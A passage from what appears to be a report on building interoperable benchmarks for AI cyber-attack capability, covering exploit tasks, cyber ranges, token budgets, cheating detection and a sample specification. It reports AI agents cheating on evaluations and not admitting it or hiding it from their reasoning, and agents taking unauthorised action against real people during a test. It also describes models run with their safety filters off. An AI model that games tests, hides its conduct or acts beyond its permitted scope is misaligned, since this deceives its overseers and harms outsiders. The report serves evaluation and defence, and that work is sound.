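CAIBench includes a more demanding variant, attack-and-defence contests in which each agent has to attack its opponent's service while patching its own and keeping it running. This is one of the few designs that test attack and defence together, but the score depends on the opponent and the scaffold as well as the model. A good match between scaffold and model improved results by up to 2.6 times. A shared benchmark could use such contests only if every laboratory tested its models against the same opponent.

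The main weakness of capture-the-flag tasks is that they are designed to be solvable. The setup reveals that a flaw exists, the system is small, and nobody is trying to stop the attack. A model that fails even the easy tasks probably can't manage a real attack without help, at least if the evaluator put enough work into elicitation. Evaluators need a harder test for models that solve every task.

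### Real software flaws

Evaluators can make tasks more realistic by using flaws that developers have found and fixed in actual programs. *CyberGym* (2025) takes its tasks from 188 projects. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the code from before the fix, and it has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The check is objective because software can run the input and record the result.

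Triggering a flaw often only crashes a program, and an attacker wants more than that. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops. The agent is given an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack that runs code the agent has no permission to run. Of the 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (which runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers) and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system.

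ExploitGym checks success in two stages. First, the agent has to submit a flag that only a successful attack could reveal. Then an AI judge reads the record of the run and decides whether the agent used the flaw it was supposed to use. The second stage changes the results considerably:

| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the intended flaw | Still successful with standard protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
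| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos Preview in flags captured but well behind in successes with the intended flaw. When agents captured a flag without using the intended flaw, they had often found a more useful one nearby. A shared benchmark can report both counts. A company that wants to know how serious a particular flaw is should use the stricter one, while an official worried about attacks should probably look at flags captured, since a criminal doesn't care which flaw works.

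AI judges also need testing. Wang and colleagues compared two of them with human experts on 58 runs. The judge that used GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, while the one that used Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two. Both judges graded most of the models, and humans settled disagreements. Only the Claude judge graded Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so their success counts may be slightly too high. Mythos Preview also received instructions that the other models didn't. The gap between 157 and 120 is large enough that these differences probably don't reverse the ranking, but the two models were tested under slightly different conditions.

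The main runs had the standard protections switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on, and the last column of the table shows the results. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 29% of the tasks it had solved, and GPT-5.5 on 18%. A benchmark that reported only the main runs would greatly overstate how often these models could attack properly configured software.

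In other ways the results may be too low. Each model had one attempt per task, limited to two hours. When Mythos Preview had six hours, it was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 had almost stopped improving after 30 minutes. Some models also refused or gave up. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw was impossible to exploit.

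Sometimes that decision may be correct. ExploitGym doesn't have a known solution for every task, so nobody knows the highest possible score. In the original experiments, all the models together solved 239 tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Security Implications* (Howroyd, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 42.4% by September 2026. If that figure covers the full set, the model solved about 380 tasks, so at least about 140 tasks that no earlier model had solved can be solved.

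Another problem with using real flaws is that a model may remember them from training, because descriptions and fixes are often public. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which also tests whether models can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is good evidence that the improvement didn't come only from memory, although 20 flaws in one program can't show how well the model attacks other targets.

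Running hundreds of these tasks is expensive. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task on ExploitGym, or about $31,000 for one pass through the benchmark. The experiments in *CyberGym* cost more than $40,000 in model access and also used 1,000 hours on specialised chips.

The same tasks can test safeguards with little extra work. The main ExploitGym runs used models with their safety filters off. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88% of runs before the agent took any action, and none of the remaining runs made progress towards an attack. These runs used ordinary prompts, and a determined attacker would try to get around the filters. Benchmarks can also use real flaws to test defence, as BountyBench does by asking models to patch them.

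### Cyber ranges

Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack across several machines. In the ranges that UK AISI uses, experts have arranged flaws into a chain that begins once the attacker has access to the network.

The best known is The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. Counting steps is useful because it allows comparisons between models that all fail to finish.

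The institute later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint achieved the 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones, compared with 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI points out that a large improvement doesn't always require a new model release. Benchmark reports therefore have to identify the exact version tested, because "Mythos Preview" could refer to either checkpoint.

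The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier one never finished it, but it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office computers, so its failure was almost no evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. Evaluators can avoid this problem by starting some runs at a later stage. The three successes are some of the first public evidence that a model can complete an attack on an industrial network, although only on a simulated one without defenders.

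Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* offers a useful way to describe how much of an attack a test covers. It divides tests into three levels:

- A task-level test covers one skill, so it can't show whether the model can plan or adapt.
- A path-level test covers several steps along one route. It measures planning over a longer period, but only part of an operation.
- A campaign-level test simulates a full attack in which the model can choose between several routes.

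Longer scenarios can show differences between models that don't appear on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though both had done well on most of Irregular's short tasks.

A range costs less to run than its complexity suggests. According to UK AISI figures reported by The Decoder, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. Ten runs would cost less than $1,000 with any of them. Most of the expense comes from the expert work of designing and building the network.

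Scores on ranges can overstate or understate what a model could do against a real network. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the scores may understate what a patient attacker with a larger token budget could achieve.

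Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders who can detect an attack and respond. They warn that this would make tests much more complex and expensive, and that results would depend on the defenders' skill. The dependence on skill is the worse problem for an interoperable benchmark, because laboratories can share a network's files but can't all use the same security team. Automated defenders would be easier to share but less realistic.

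### Zero Energy, a hardened range with no planted route

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the institute built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

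The network has separate areas for corporate systems, management and research. A model starts on a machine connected to the network, without login details. It succeeds if it obtains a stored form of the main administrator's password for the research area, which gives it control of the Windows systems there. The designers didn't plant a route to this goal, and they added protections that The Last Ones lacks, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted traffic inside the network, and automated security software on the machines.

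The institute expected that no model released in 2026 would manage this, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. These were the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

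Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of that model between 10 and 13 November.

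UK AISI also saw behaviour that none of its earlier ranges had produced. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This fits with the network having no planted route, since a model couldn't succeed just by looking for a weakness that a designer had left.

The institute described several limits on the result:

- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine. They should have had to break into the company's outward-facing machines first.
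- Automated security software was running, but there was no security team and no human or AI response to an attack.
- A set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems, and the goal was narrow.
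- The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions.

The router error mainly affects how the result should be described. The result shows that the models could take control of the company's research systems from a starting position similar to that of an attacker who has already got in, but not that they could break in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start, in which case the comparison between the models still holds. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came close to completing The Last Ones, so its failure on Zero Energy also shows how much harder the new range is.

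The lack of a security team also limits the conclusion, because the median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give real defenders time to notice something. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, said the results aren't proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evidence that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that the newest models could perhaps compromise some UK companies' networks on their own.

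UK AISI describes its findings as a minimum. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide might improve the models' performance. The institute didn't test how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result covers only autonomous attacks.

Success rates on Zero Energy no longer separate the best models. OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in one generation, so the benchmark can't show how much harder a network the Astra models could handle. Time and cost still separate them, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of its predecessor's time. A shared range should record both, and it should have intermediate goals like those in The Last Ones.

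The next version will have stronger isolation between parts of the network and two starting positions, one inside and one outside. These changes will fix the router problem, but they will also make the range a different test, so another laboratory that runs the corrected version won't be able to compare its success rate directly with the one from December.

### Live targets with no planted flaw

The most realistic tests use products that people run, with no flaw added for the model to find. This removes the main artificial feature of most other tests, the guarantee that a solution exists. It also leaves evaluators without an answer key, so they need another way to judge a task's difficulty and score partial progress.

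Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the company's attempt to solve this. Each task has an environment, such as a phone, a router or a current version of a database, and a specific objective, such as reading a contact list without permission. Each task also has a configuration, which sets the starting position, tools, information and budget. These are the same for every model, but each model can choose its own route to the objective.

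Before any model attempts a task, Irregular predicts how hard it will be. It considers how much experts have already examined the software, how complex the software is, how strong its protections are, what access the model starts with, and how many steps an attack would probably need. Irregular then rates the task Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. After the runs, it compares its predictions with the models' results.

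A full success requires a flag that appears only when the model reaches the objective. To detect partial progress, Irregular leaves markers in the environment. For example, a browser shouldn't be able to find out which other apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If a model attacking through the browser mentions that name, it has probably got past one of the phone's protections. Experts review the attempts that need interpretation, with help from an AI agent whose grading Irregular checks against theirs.

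In the most detailed public results, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The increase is clear, but the difficulty bands look less reliable. If the predicted difficulties were accurate, success would fall from Easy to Hard. But GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in all three bands, and both models did better on Hard tasks than Medium ones. Chance could explain some of this, especially if the bands are small. The total of 86 is probably better evidence than a claim that the model can solve 39% of hard problems. The Elite results are also hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of those tasks have a solution.

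Some individual successes are strong evidence even without a difficulty rating. GPT-6 Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and exploited it to run its own code on the server. It also found a way to change text messages on an up-to-date phone without the necessary permission. These flaws existed in real products, so there is no need to ask whether the test resembled the real world, though the configuration can still make a difference. In a successful attack on a browser, one of its main protections was off, and a complete attack would have needed a further flaw.

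Live targets keep changing as companies update their products and previously unknown flaws become public. Irregular handles this with snapshots, which are dated versions of the benchmark that record the tasks, software versions, configurations and scoring rules. But a snapshot can still get easier as information about its software spreads. Irregular therefore says that models should run on the same snapshot at the same time, and that a June result for one model isn't comparable with a September result for another.

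This seriously limits a snapshot's use in a standard. Two laboratories could use one to rank models tested in the same week, but they couldn't use it to set a fixed threshold, such as 100 solved tasks, and apply it to every new model for years. A successful test also uses up part of the benchmark, because the evaluator has to report new flaws so that developers can fix them.

UK AISI ran a smaller test of this kind on its own cloud research platform. One leading model found a five-step sequence that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. It used less than £150 worth of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth. The institute's engineers could understand the route but thought a routine review probably wouldn't have found it. A test like this is excellent value for a security team but of little use as a shared benchmark, because other laboratories don't have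 that platform and the institute had every reason to fix the problem.

Testing capable agents also puts outsiders at risk. In a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, UK AISI discovered that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since changed how it secures its evaluations, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access. Isolation makes a test safer but can make it less realistic, because real attackers can look things up online.

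### How much realism a shared benchmark needs

More realistic tests cost more to build, but not always more to run. Zero Energy took five months to build and needed outside specialists, and FrontierCyber requires racks of physical devices that evaluators can reset to the same state before each run. But twelve runs of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 at the median price, while one pass through ExploitGym with GPT-5.5 cost about 15 times as much, mostly because ExploitGym has more tasks.

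Testing on Zero Energy costs less in total, but it also provides narrower evidence. Twelve successes on one network show that a model can beat that network reliably, but not how it would do on a different one. ExploitGym gives each model only one attempt per task, so it provides little evidence about reliability, but it covers hundreds of flaws in many programs. A shared benchmark needs both repeated attempts and a wide range of tasks.

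Every participating laboratory could start by running the same core: a small set of capture-the-flag tasks, a larger set of recent software flaws tested with protections on and off, and at least one cyber range. The capture-the-flag tasks would still be useful after the best models had solved them all. Irregular notes that laboratories can use such tests to compare smaller models and confirm that a model has reached a certain level. The tasks could also reveal mistakes in a laboratory's set-up, since a leading model that suddenly fails easy tasks probably has a broken tool or too small a budget. A few well-equipped laboratories could add live targets and run them at the same time.

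Some decisions need the most realistic tests. OpenAI defines its "Critical" cyber threshold partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A perfect score on question sets and capture-the-flag tasks might provide little evidence of that ability. Howroyd reports that OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level. Yet Irregular, which tested the same model with OpenAI's cooperation, concluded that its abilities didn't extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both judgements could be reasonable if the two companies tested different systems or meant different things by "hardened". A shared benchmark would have to list the protections a target needs to count as hardened.

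The table shows which decisions about release, access, procurement and defence planning each type of task can inform. Decisions about limited access also require evidence about identity checks, which none of the five types of task provides.

| Task type | What a good result shows | Main reason for caution | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | The model knows facts and terms | It may be unable to act on them | Procurement of tools for research and classification |
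| Capture-the-flag tasks | The model can use individual skills | The systems are small and designers planted the flaws | Release, as an early warning that a model needs harder tests; defence planning, by tracking cheap and free models |
| Real software flaws | The model can trigger, exploit or patch flaws in actual programs | It may remember the flaw, and protections may be off | Procurement of tools that find and patch flaws; release; defence planning, especially how quickly to install updates |
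| Cyber ranges | The model can complete a whole attack on a network | Most ranges are small and have no human defenders | Release; access, by showing how much harm the restrictions have to prevent; defence planning |
| Live targets with no planted flaw | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in current products | Targets change, and few laboratories can repeat the test | Release and access for the most capable models; defence planning, including urgent repairs |

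## Writing the specification so that another laboratory can run the same test

Two laboratories can use the same task files and still run different tests, so whoever publishes a shared benchmark has to write a specification that fixes every choice likely to change the score. The specification needs to cover the model, the scaffold, the resources the model gets, the rules it must follow and the records the laboratory keeps.

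In their general advice on running benchmarks, NIST and an international network of government evaluators both advise evaluators to make these choices deliberately and write them down. A specification instead sets most of them in advance.

### NIST AI 800-2

On 30 January 2026, NIST released a first draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). It covers tests of language models and agents in which software scores the answers without a person judging each one. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that deploy, develop or independently test AI systems. The draft has a glossary and three parts.

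The first part is about objectives. Under Practice 1.1, evaluators define what they want to find out, and under Practice 1.2, they select benchmarks that fit.

The second part covers implementing and running the test. Evaluators have to design a protocol (the full set of procedures for a run) that balances comparability, realism and cost, which often conflict. For example, a two-hour limit makes a test cheaper but less realistic, because real attackers can take weeks. The draft also discusses scaffolds and the isolated environments in which agents run. According to the Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a response to the draft, the second part also covers limits on tokens, time and cost, and rules for when to stop a run.

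The third part deals with analysing and reporting results, a subject whose statistics NIST develops further in a separate publication, NIST AI 800-3.

The draft leaves out a lot, mostly on purpose. It concentrates on what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. It doesn't cover tests that need human participants or human graders. NIST planned separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, including its November draft on uplift. The Box Commons also asked NIST to address evaluations for certification, where an evaluator's freedom to choose the settings becomes a problem. A supplier that needs a certain score to win a contract has a reason to choose the most flattering conditions.

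General guidance can't set the token budget or the list of permitted websites for a particular cyber benchmark. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives that job to benchmark developers, who should document what a model may use and which rules belong in its instructions.

NIST took comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 and doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December. The final version may appear under a new number, since NIST gave the uplift draft a number from a different series, SP 2400-801.

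### The international network's advice

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Some members also test models together, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In July 2026 the network published advice for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It builds on NIST's draft and follows much the same order, but the two differ in scope:

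| | NIST AI 800-2 | International network |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Deployers, developers and third-party evaluators | Third-party evaluators |
| Tests of agents | Included | Out of scope, though many of the practices apply |
| Results | One of the three parts covers analysis and reporting | Interpretation is out of scope |
| Elicitation | Included, under the name "performance optimisation" | The most detailed part, with advice on dividing up the tasks |

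Excluding agents leaves a serious gap for cyber, because almost every cyber test except a question set involves an agent. The network refers readers to several other documents for help with scaffolds and isolated environments. One of these is NIST AI 800-2, an unfinished American draft, so international advice on cyber testing depends partly on it.

The network helps with one of the hardest decisions, whether to test all models under identical conditions or try to get the best from each. It says scoring should always be the same, but generation, which is how the model produces its answers, can vary if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. A cyber specification could use this distinction to define two kinds of run. Every laboratory would do a fixed run with the same scaffold and settings, and those with enough staff could add a best-effort run and report it separately.

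For elicitation, the network recommends dividing the tasks into three groups. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, use 70–80% of the tasks to tune their prompts and settings, and keep 20–30% for the final score, so that they don't report results on tasks they tuned for. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and they don't work well for small cyber benchmarks. With Cybench's 40 tasks, the final group would contain 8 to 12, so each task would be worth 8 to 12 percentage points. A cyber range can't be divided if it consists of one computer network. The benchmark's publisher should therefore supply separate practice tasks, so that laboratories can tune their set-ups without using the scored tasks.

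### Settings that change the score

The specification should require the exact model version, the host and the date, because a model's name isn't enough to identify it. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had different success rates on The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The same checkpoint can also perform differently depending on which company hosts it. A host may limit how much text the model can handle at once, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Before the full test, a laboratory can run a few practice tasks and investigate if its results are far from the published ones.

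Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before acting. More effort usually improves results but costs more. Evaluators can reduce the randomness in a model's output, but some variation remains even at the lowest randomness setting, for example because of how the host groups requests from different users.

The scaffold can change a score by several percentage points, so the specification should identify its exact code and list the tools it provides. The scaffold also affects whether other settings matter. When UK AISI gave models 50 million tokens per attempt, it added a tool that condensed the history of the run, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. A laboratory that copied the budget but not the tool might see little benefit from the extra tokens.

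Network access can make a task more realistic, but it can also let the model look up the answer. NIST had been running SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state a preferred set-up, so NIST discovered the difference by reading other evaluators' transcripts. NIST's *Background* describes another case, in which the testing company Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks and the models' performance fell by about 15%.

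NIST now runs coding tests entirely offline. In cyber tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit an approved list of websites, because some internet use is legitimate, such as reading a program's documentation. UK AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests to match what a real attacker would have. It tightened the controls after agents acted against real people during an evaluation, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. Laboratories must contain every test environment so that agents can't act against outside systems. US agencies advise laboratories to assume that agents will find gaps in the controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

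Hints are easy to overlook because they can look like part of the task. *Cybench* provides subtasks that divide each puzzle into smaller steps. A laboratory that shows the model these subtasks runs an easier test than one that shows only the final goal, because the subtasks reveal part of the solution. Even a sentence saying which program contains the flaw can save the model a long search. The simplest solution is to specify the exact wording of the prompt.

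The specification also has to state whether the developer's safeguards are on. UK AISI ran its Zero Energy range with cyber safeguards disabled, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards active. A low score with safeguards on could mean the model lacks the skill or refused the task. Capability tests should therefore run with safeguards off if possible, and tests of the public product should run with them on. If evaluators try to get around the safeguards, the record should include their methods.

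### The token budget

A token budget can determine whether a model gets any credit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that no model in an institute study completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A laboratory with a limit of 10 million would have reported a 0% success rate for every model.

The number of completed steps shows the effect of the token budget in more detail. UK AISI plotted the average number of steps against tokens used, and the models kept making progress as the budget grew. The averages of 22 steps for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore apply only to a budget of 100 million tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, which is enough to take a model from 10 steps to about 16.

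The institute didn't run every model with the same token budget, so a comparison of their final results would reflect differences in budget as well as differences between models. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 runs of up to 10 million but only five of up to 100 million, and GPT-4o had none above 10 million.

The budget also has a large effect on shorter tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with Irregular, describes giving models much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

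UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If its success rate rises with the logarithm of the token budget, it would reach about 17.5% with 10 million. Three laboratories using these budgets could therefore correctly report scores of 5%, 17.5% and 30% for the same model.

A low limit can also hide progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. But on a benchmark of medical questions, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, as it often can in hacking, where an attempt to get into a system either works or doesn't.

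Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose ten attempts at $5 each produce one success, ten at $10 produce four, and ten at $40 produce five. The costs per success are $50, $25 and $80, so $10 per attempt is the most efficient budget. This is useful for understanding criminals who want to save money, but a government-backed attacker might be willing to pay $80 per success. The most efficient budget also differs between models, so a shared benchmark can't use it to set one lasting limit.

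The budget could instead depend on how long the task takes a human. The Decoder reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. These figures are based partly on 78 of the institute's cyber tasks. But they are only a rough guide, since Mythos Preview needed no more than 2.5 million tokens for tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours.

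The best solution is probably to set a high token limit and record how many tokens the model had used at each success or completed step. One run of 100 million tokens would then also provide results for 10 million and 50 million. A laboratory with less money could stop at 10 million and compare its result with the same point in the longer run. This works only if every laboratory gives the model the same information about its token budget, since an agent that is told it is running out of tokens may change its approach.

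Laboratories also have to count tokens the same way. Suppose an agent calls the model 100 times, and each time the model rereads 50,000 tokens of history and writes 1,000 new ones. A laboratory that counts all tokens will record 5.1 million, while one that counts only new tokens will record 100,000.

A large token budget isn't always expensive. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 40 similar tasks would cost about $4,000 per model. Dividing the same budget into more attempts can also change the result. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but on The Last Ones all ten short attempts would have failed. On easier tasks, ten short attempts might find more solutions than one long one because the model could start again after a mistake.

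### Cheating and transcript review

A specification also needs to distinguish solving a task from getting the points for it. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model knew it was breaking a rule.

NIST describes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the answer, for example from a published walkthrough or a file the evaluator left in the environment by mistake. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring software without doing the intended task.

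Successful cheating was rare on most of NIST's benchmarks in late 2025. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench runs and 4.8% of runs on its internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws. On CVE-Bench, they cheated by producing the required effect on a target without using the flaw being tested. According to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks, so fixing those tasks would prevent much of the cheating.

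Attempts were far more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly. More recent evidence suggests that cheating is widespread among the best models. In July 2026 UK AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat. CyberScoop reports that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Evaluators therefore can't just ask a model whether it followed the rules.

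Cheating can make a comparison unfair even if both laboratories use identical software, because it disadvantages models that solve tasks as the evaluator intended. Clear rules help, but they shouldn't forbid ordinary research. NIST's old instructions for CVE-Bench banned agents from looking up any further information about a flaw, although NIST thought it reasonable for them to download the affected program's source code, as a human researcher might. The new instructions allow agents to download the source code but not to look up analyses of the flaw. They also state that an agent must use the flaw in the task description, and that achieving the required effect any other way counts as a failure.

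Laboratories then have to check whether agents followed the rules. NIST has AI models read the transcripts, the full records of what the agents did, and flag suspicious runs for people to check. Its method has four main features:

- The early AI reviewers were deliberately oversensitive, because people could discard false alarms more easily than find cases that the reviewers had missed.
- Several models review each transcript, and NIST combines their judgements.
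- The reviewers receive the intended solution, which makes it easier to recognise an unintended one.
- They also receive examples of what to flag and what to ignore on each benchmark.

The specification should define how to score a run in which the agent cheated. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 of 10 runs but cheats in one of those five. Counting that run as a failure gives a success rate of 40%, while discarding it gives 4 out of 9, or 44%. NIST suggests discarding such runs when they are rare and adding an automatic check that marks them as failures when they are common. For a shared benchmark, marking them as failures is better because every model keeps the same number of runs.

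### Shared software and formats

A specification is easier to follow if most of it is in the software. Benchmark developers can package a test environment as containers or virtual machines, which are copies of computer systems that another laboratory can start in the same state. In *Cybench*, each task consists of a description, starter files and a program that checks the answer. Most task formats need similar parts. NIST would also like developers to provide the intended solution in a consistent format so that AI reviewers can use it.

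Inspect is UK AISI's software for running evaluations. It sends requests to models, gives agents tools, handles errors and keeps logs. Its ready-made tests include *Cybench*, which a laboratory can install with two commands. The international network also recommends Moonshot, similar software from Singapore. Both let an evaluator change the model without rewriting the tasks. Inspect can restrict which websites an agent can reach, so the benchmark's publisher can put a rule about network access in the package.

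If shared software contains a mistake, every laboratory that uses it may get the same wrong score. The software's default settings can also change between versions, so laboratories should report the version number with their results.

Benchmarks need version numbers too. The international network recommends a common system with three numbers, such as 1.0.0. Developers change the first number when the design changes significantly, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. But a bug fix can make a benchmark much harder, as UK AISI's planned correction of the router error in Zero Energy may do. Developers of cyber benchmarks should therefore change the first number whenever a change could affect scores, even if the code barely changes.

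Results need a common format as well. Developers publish them in blog posts, model documentation and leaderboards, often without the settings. A machine-readable record would put the model version, host, code version, settings and scores in standard fields. Software could then check whether two results came from the same conditions before putting them in one chart. The record should also label each run as practice, debugging or final scoring, because a laboratory could otherwise publish the best of its practice runs by mistake.

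Security specialists already share several kinds of information this way:

| Format | What it does | What a benchmark could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Gives each publicly known software flaw a unique identifier | Permanent identifiers for tasks and their versions |
| SCAP | Lets different scanners run the same security checks and report the results in a standard form | A common format for both the test and its result |
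| STIX | Describes attackers, their methods and signs of an intrusion so that organisations can exchange the information | Standard descriptions of the attacker that a task simulates |

SCAP, which NIST maintains, is the closest precedent because it standardises tests as well as descriptions. But a SCAP scanner checks facts such as whether a computer has a particular update, and it should get the same answer every time. An AI agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and its chances depend on its token budget. A benchmark record therefore needs fields that SCAP doesn't have, covering attempts, tokens and scaffolds.

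### A specification for one task

The following specification is for an invented task, LEDGER-01. The agent has to retrieve a protected payroll file from a small company's simulated network.

| Field | Required value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | LEDGER-01, version 2.0.0 |
| Construct | Ability to reach protected data on a small network without human help |
| Not measured | Breaking in from outside, avoiding human defenders, helping a human attacker |
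| Environment | Three virtual machines, with a checksum for each to show that nobody has altered it; full reset before every attempt |
| Starting position | An ordinary employee's account on one machine |
| Success | The agent submits a random string from the payroll file; the string is different for each attempt |
| Defences | Standard protections and automated security software on; no human defenders |
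| Model | Exact version, host, date, reasoning effort and randomness settings |
| Safeguards | Off for the main result; a separate result with them on |
| Scaffold and tools | Reference scaffold, version 1.3, with a command line, a file editor and a tool that condenses the history |
| Token budget | 50 million per attempt, counting all text read, reread or written; results also recorded at 2.5 million and 10 million; the model doesn't know the limit |
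| Time limit | 24 hours per attempt |
| Attempts | Ten, each starting from the beginning; the score is the share that succeed |
| Network access | Software packages and an approved list of documentation sites |
| Hints | None; the prompt is the same word for word in every laboratory |
| Rules | No searching for solutions to this task and no interference with the scorer |
| Transcript review | Two AI reviewers for every attempt and a person for every success; cheating counts as failure |
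| Result record | All the values above, the logs, and the tokens used at each success |

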